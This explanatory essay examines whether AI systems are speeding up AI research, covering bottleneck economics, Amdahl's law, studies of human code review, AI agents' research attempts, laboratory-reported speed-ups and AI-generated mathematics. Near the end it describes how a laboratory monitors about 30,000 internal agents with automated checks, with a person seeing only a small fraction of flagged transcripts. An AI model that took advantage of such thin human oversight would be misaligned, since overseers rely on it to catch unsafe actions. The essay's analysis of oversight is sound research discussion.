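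But progress can still accelerate as problems get harder if the number of researchers grows fast enough. When the researchers are machines, their work can help produce more of them. In the idea-production equation used earlier, the outcome depends on whether λ+φ is greater than 1. Thorstad gives good reasons to expect φ to be low, but they don't establish the value of λ+φ.

Thorstad's evidence on computing power is less convincing. He reports that exponentially more computing has produced only steady gains in chess and Go ratings. But on the usual rating scale, a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of about ten to one. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating grows linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, multiplying by about ten each decade. Thorstad is right that anyone who predicts an explosion should say which scale they mean.

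### Experiments that have to wait

A bottleneck can slow research more than the difficulty of ideas does. The table shows how much faster a research project would go if machines sped up the thinking but some parts, such as waiting for experiments, took as long as before.

| Share of the work that can't go faster | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
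| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.9 times |
| 2% | 8.5 times | 48 times |
| None | 10 times | 1,000 times |

Yudkowsky guesses that brains running a thousand times faster would make progress fifty times faster, which implies that about 2% of the work can't be sped up. In Thorstad's example, a tenth of the work can't be sped up, so progress can become at most ten times faster. Nobody has measured this share for AI research as a whole.

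Running experiments at the same time is faster, but it can require many more of them. Suppose a design involves ten choices, each between two options and each dependent on how the previous ones turned out. If each round requires training a new AI system for three months, a laboratory that settles the choices one after another needs two and a half years. It could finish in three months by trying all the combinations at once, but that would take 1,024 training runs. With thirty choices, it would take more than a billion. More intelligent researchers could shorten the process by guessing which experiments to skip, but extra copies of the same researcher would help much less.

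The copies also have to coordinate. A group of people who all read everything the others write can produce only about four times as much as one person. If machines read a thousand times faster than they write, the limit for a group of them would be a thousand times the output of one machine. Identical copies are also likely to share blind spots, which would make them worse at catching one another's mistakes than people with different backgrounds.

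None of these limits is permanent. Machines might invent faster chips, more accurate simulations or better ways of dividing work. If these improvements kept pace with the growing number of machine researchers, progress could continue to accelerate. If they came more slowly, additional machines would spend more and more of their time waiting or repeating one another's work.

### How strong is the loop?

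In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or the computing power used for training. They reject Good's claim that a machine that designs better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion, because ideas may become harder to find or a bottleneck may break the loop of self-improvement.

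Their basic measure is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing it takes to train a system to a given level. As one example, they note that the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is an improvement of about two and a half times a year. More efficient algorithms affect further progress in two ways:

1. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, usually for the worse.
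2. They make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find the next improvement.

The strength of each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The second effect is the product of the elasticities along the chain. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a 1% gain in efficiency makes AI 0.8% more capable, and that each 1% of capability speeds up the search for improvements by 1.5%. The second effect is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. If the increasing difficulty of finding ideas contributes −0.5, the total is 0.7. Acceleration sustains itself only if the total is above 1, so progress would gradually slow unless people added more researchers or computers. If each 1% of capability sped up the search by 2% instead, the total would be 1.1 and the growth rate would keep rising.

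Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate of where AI research now stands, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI maintains, to measure capability. The loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, that would multiply productivity by 2.4, compared with about 4 at the 15% threshold.

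On this estimate, the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself. AI can still improve very quickly because companies keep adding computing power and staff. The gain per point has also been rising, so Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out crossing the threshold soon. Crossing it wouldn't guarantee an endless explosion, since the elasticities could fall again once something ran short. Machines might also improve more at a narrow set of tasks useful for AI research than at other work.

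The numbers deserve little confidence. Two of the economists wrote about an earlier version of the paper for METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and said the most uncertain link is how much an increase in capability speeds up the search for better algorithms. They found reasons why an acceleration might fade, but none strong enough to rule out a long and rapid one.

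Cunningham and colleagues list five inputs that could become bottlenecks. Four are data and the computing power for training AI systems, running them and doing experiments. A shortage of any of these would slow human and machine researchers alike. The fifth is human labour. It would be a bottleneck if AI could do only some parts of research and people had to do the rest, for instance because AI was poor at choosing promising problems.

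## How much do human limits slow AI research today?

In late 2026, AI research is roughly divided between people and AI models. At Anthropic, the company's AI model, Claude, writes most of the code, while people choose the problems and judge the results. How much people slow the research depends on how large their share of the work is and whether it is shrinking.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a project used to take 100 days. People still do 10 days of the work at their old speed, and machines do the other 90 a hundred times faster, in 0.9 of a day. The project now takes 10.9 days, so it goes about nine times as fast. In general, if people keep a share h of the original work and the rest runs s times faster, the time needed falls from 1 to h + (1−h)/s, and

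speed-up = 1 / (h + (1−h)/s)

Even if the machines' part took no time, the people's part would still take 10 days, so the speed-up can never exceed 1/h, which is 10 here. Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors would speed up computers less than people hoped, because some steps have to run one after another.

People's work takes up 92% of the shortened project. Making the machines ten times faster again would save less than a day and raise the speed-up from 9.2 to 9.9. If the machines took over half of the people's 10 days at their current speed, the speed-up would be 16.8. So a laboratory with fast machines gains most by giving them more of the human steps. If h halved every year, the ceiling would double every year. The earlier example, in which a team needed 1.5 years of thinking in every round, assumed that h never shrinks.

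The human share can also grow, because machine output may create new checking work for people. If people need one day to check every ten days' worth of machine work, the project above takes 19.9 days and goes only five times as fast. At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and human review of that code became a new bottleneck.

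### Weak links

In the economists' version, the hardest task to automate sets the pace. Philippe Aghion and the two Joneses, Benjamin and Charles, argued in a 2017 paper on AI that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve. Amdahl's law is the strict case, in which every project needs human and machine work in fixed proportions. Economists usually let one replace the other to some extent:

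Y = (½M^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Y is output, M is machine effort and H is human effort, and all three start at 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one kind of effort can replace the other. If σ is 2, ten times as much machine effort more than quadruples output, and output has no ceiling. Whenever σ is below 1, the scarcer kind of effort limits output. If σ is 0.25, for example, ten times as much machine effort raises output by 26%, and so does a million times as much.

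Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, estimate σ at 0.25 for AI and human effort in software. Using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, they compared developers who took up an AI tool with similar ones who hadn't. They found that coding activity rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code, by 140% with agents that work alongside the programmer, and by 180% with agents that work alone. But projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%, according to MIT Sloan. In the formula, 2.8 times as much machine effort (a 180% rise) raises output by 24%, close to the figure for releases, though the equal weights are only an illustration.

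They also found moderately more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in total usage. The flat usage may have little to do with programming, since people have only so many hours to spend on apps. This limit should affect AI research less, because a better way of training AI doesn't need an audience. The formula also keeps H fixed, whereas programmers who no longer type code can spend the time on testing or planning. Companies may need years to reorganise in this way, so early estimates could be too low.

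In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) notes that computers invert matrices at enormous speed, but a person still decides which matrix to invert. He treats such human steps as weak links and concludes that economic growth won't accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of them. In a preliminary paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. They argue that automation helps mainly by moving tasks from people to machines, which improve faster.

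The resulting forecasts are modest. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites two of the paper's figures: output 4% higher by 2040, and a growth explosion that might become detectable after 2100. In the paper's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. The blogger Bayesian Investor, in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects automation to come sooner and so predicts at least 30%. Both sides can accept the formula and still disagree about how soon the human share will shrink.

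These forecasts are also about whole economies, which include nursing, construction and cooking. An AI laboratory needs far fewer kinds of work, so its weak links could disappear decades earlier than those in the wider economy.

### Twice the code, twice the reviewing

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests per engineer, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reads before it is merged.

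*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers chose when to start using AI, and the early adopters were already unusually productive. The study therefore compared each developer with their own earlier record, and used developers whose AI use hadn't changed to account for company-wide trends.

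Developers produced about 12% more pull requests when they started using AI, and the gain grew as they kept using it. The company approached its target in the tenth month. By then, about 90% of pull requests were labeled as written by AI. With strict controls for the calendar month, the gain from AI was about 1.5 times. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase, and the new pull requests were larger than before, so developers weren't just splitting the same work into more requests. But developers gained hardly anything in the company's older code.

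Each reviewer now had about twice as many pull requests to handle. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers covered more of them than people did, and the people who still reviewed increasingly approved changes without comment. Even so, the company didn't have to undo or repair a larger share of changes after merging them. Human review was a bottleneck, and people mostly stopped relying on it, apparently with little harm. The automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or people may never have caught much. Some faults may also take longer to appear than the study lasted. He and colleagues consider the company an unusually favourable site because it was keen on AI and didn't limit its use, so most companies should expect smaller gains.

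Human review doesn't always improve an AI's work. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Working together helped when people were better than the AI at the task and hurt when the AI was better. The experiments used systems from 2023 or earlier. As AI improves, adding a person should hurt performance on more tasks, unless people learn when to leave a correct answer alone.

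Reviewers also check less if they trust the machine too much. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this in an experiment, but the reviewers were apparently language models, so the results are only suggestive about people. When the experimenters told reviewers that 3% of drafts contained an error, though the true rate was 30%, the reviewers checked no sources in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of briefs. When reviewers knew the true rate, they did some checking in every review and no wrong figure got through. Misplaced trust saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but led to an average of 135 minutes of later damage.

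The same paper gives a rule for deciding when to stop checking. If the highest acceptable error rate is q, checking can stop after about 3/q pieces of work in a row have been found error-free. If q is 1%, that means 300 pieces, because if the true error rate were as high as 1%, the chance of 300 error-free results in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If only one error in ten thousand is acceptable, the rule requires 30,000 error-free results. If people have to do this checking, their speed limits how soon they can safely hand over the most sensitive work.

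### Good engineering, poor judgement

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could do every stage of research before review. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. For each question, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, further credit for experiments and full internet access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

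The agents did all the engineering without help, but both authors rejected the results outright, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had sensible first ideas, close to those of the original researchers. They then tested these ideas on small or artificial data sets, treated the weak negative results as findings, and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Both agents spent less than half of their model credit. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

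The agents had also sent their drafts to AI reviewers for dozens of rounds of revision, and the reviewers never recommended acceptance. The reviewers raised many of the objections that the human authors made later, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing course.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. Laboratories have also released stronger models since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them on more papers.

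Agents do much better when somebody has already defined success. In April 2026 Anthropic gave agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor alone, and 100% meant doing as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents designed their own experiments and reached 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, which cost about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

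Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement. It had its models suggest a next step at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction. Another model, rather than a person, then compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice, with access to how the session turned out. It rated the AI's suggestion better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the AI's suggestion better only about 20% of the time. So the models are improving, but mostly at avoiding people's mistakes.

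Anthropic argues that choosing directions is a single-digit percentage of the work, so people who did only that could still oversee very fast research. By Amdahl's law, if the human share h is 5%, research could speed up at most 20-fold. But this argument treats judgement as a separate step that people can finish before the machines begin. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested needed judgement throughout, to notice that a data set was too small or that an approach had failed. They did perhaps nine tenths of the tasks in a research project but produced nothing that the researchers would accept.

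### What the laboratories report

Most figures about AI research come from the companies that do it, and the estimates differ enormously. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls the companies' disclosures "patchy" and "voluntary". An assessment that METR published on 5 November 2026 is an exception, because METR's researchers had eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and staff.

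| What was measured at Anthropic | Increase | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer, 2024 to spring 2026 | 8 times | Anthropic's count |
| Staff output with AI, March 2026 | 4 times | Median guess of 130 employees |
| Staff output with AI, October 2026 | 12 times | Informal polls |
| Pace of model improvement, Haiku 5.5 report | 1.7 times | Anthropic's estimate |
| Pace of model improvement, October 2026 | 1.9 times | METR's estimate from Anthropic's data |

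Anthropic says the first figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. But METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) calculates that the figure implies each researcher's effective output has more than doubled, if the new code is as good as the old. Others at METR disagree, and Kwa notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

A reader's comment beneath Kwa's note argues that if research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, and the other work used to take half of a researcher's time, the output of useful code can at most double. An eightfold increase would be possible only if the other work had taken no more than an eighth of the time. Otherwise, much of the new code must be for things that people wouldn't have bothered with before. Anthropic mentions some of these, such as exploratory tools and clean-up jobs that engineers had put off for years.

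The polls are even weaker evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company for relying on a small staff survey and for overlooking that research could speed up substantially before AI did all of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses test scores instead. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty, and is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and doesn't yet make the advances alone.

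These numbers give a rough upper limit on the share of the work that hasn't sped up. Progress is 1.9 times as fast as before. If 80% of the increase comes from AI, then AI alone made progress 1.72 times as fast, and by Amdahl's law at most 58% of the old work can still be going at its old speed. If half of the earlier progress came from growing computing power, and that half kept its old pace, research must have sped up about 2.4 times, and the limit falls to 41%. Either way, a large part of the work could still be holding the rest back. But that part includes the time computers need to run experiments, and public data don't separate this from the time people need to think.

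Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the improvement. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next year, but it has little confidence in that finding. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, as saying that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say by how much.

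Anthropic's own reports had been more cautious. In September the company still found no sustained doubling of its pace. Its estimate in that month's report on Claude Opus 5.5 was at least 1.5 times, according to the blogger Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities of public models were also becoming harder to measure.

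Anthropic also estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of its research work, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the work, but does none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic used AI to help make these ratings, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* points out that there is no standard method for them.

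OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Help Net Security reported that, by OpenAI's own figures, people still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

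### Who reads 722 manuscripts?

If checking becomes the slow step, it matters whether machines can do that too, and mathematics is the most favourable case. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems, and that the average result used as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. At three hours per manuscript, the total is under 2,200 hours of ChatGPT Pro, excluding failures, which is about as many hours as one person works in a year.

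Mathematicians normally need months or years to accept a major result, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI made the first corrections only a day after publishing the papers, withdrawing three manuscripts because of a sign error and revising fourteen others.

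By then about 42% of the main results had a formal version in Lean, the language that the volunteers in the algebra project used. If there is one main result per family, that is about 156 results whose steps nobody has to reread. Checking the other 216 would take 18 years of work if a specialist needed a month for each. OpenAI plans to formalise more of the results. As recently as February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reported that, for the ten research-level problems the company had attempted, correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

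As in the algebra project, a reader still has to decide whether the formal version means what the manuscript claims. Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock* makes this point about translating an informal proof into code. Lean also can't check whether somebody proved the theorem decades ago or whether anyone has a use for it. AI could search the literature for earlier proofs. Judging importance is harder to automate because it depends partly on what people want to understand.

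That may not matter much for progress in mathematics alone. A machine can use one verified theorem to prove the next without anyone having read either. Mathematicians might then know that hundreds of statements were true but take years to understand why. This would be close to what Vinge meant by a Singularity, though only in one subject.

Other sciences have nothing like Lean. No program can certify in advance that a new way of training AI will work on a model a thousand times larger. The method Anthropic's agents produced, for example, didn't transfer cleanly. Researchers have to run the experiment and then decide whether it measured the right thing.

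Researchers have traditionally relied on peer review for part of this checking. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, argues that one author can now generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a conference committee can read in a cycle. He expects AI to end up reviewing papers written by AI. Some conferences have started to try AI review. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) reports that 92% of participants in trials at two conferences found the AI's comments helpful, and that 35% of theory-paper authors discovered gaps that took more than an hour to fix. These figures reflect authors' opinions and don't measure how many errors the AI missed. Anthropic looked at missed errors directly and estimated that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website.

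An automated reviewer could replace human reviewers well before it was reliable, because human reviewers are not very reliable either. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

### Steps that people keep by choice

Some research steps still need people because the work would fail without them. Evidence from Kirgis and colleagues suggests that choosing a research design and knowing when to abandon it were steps of this kind in mid-2026. Other human steps remain because people want somebody to be responsible. For example, taking responsibility for a proof does not affect whether it is correct, but OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that people take responsibility for the correctness of the arguments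 the company's system generated.

Safety checks can also remain after they are no longer technically necessary. About 30,000 AI agents work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, and they made more than a billion decisions in August. Anthropic would have needed more than 1,600 full-time staff to spend one second on each. Instead, a program checks every action before it happens, and another flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. A person sees around 50 of these.

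This arrangement hardly slows research, because people see so little of the work. If Anthropic required someone to understand every change before adopting it, the company would move only as fast as people can read. Human limits determine how much such a rule would slow research, but they don't force anyone to adopt it.

A competitor can refuse to slow down. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for all leading laboratories to slow down voluntarily. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. Anthropic says it would probably slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. It thinks a pause by one laboratory would mainly change which company leads.
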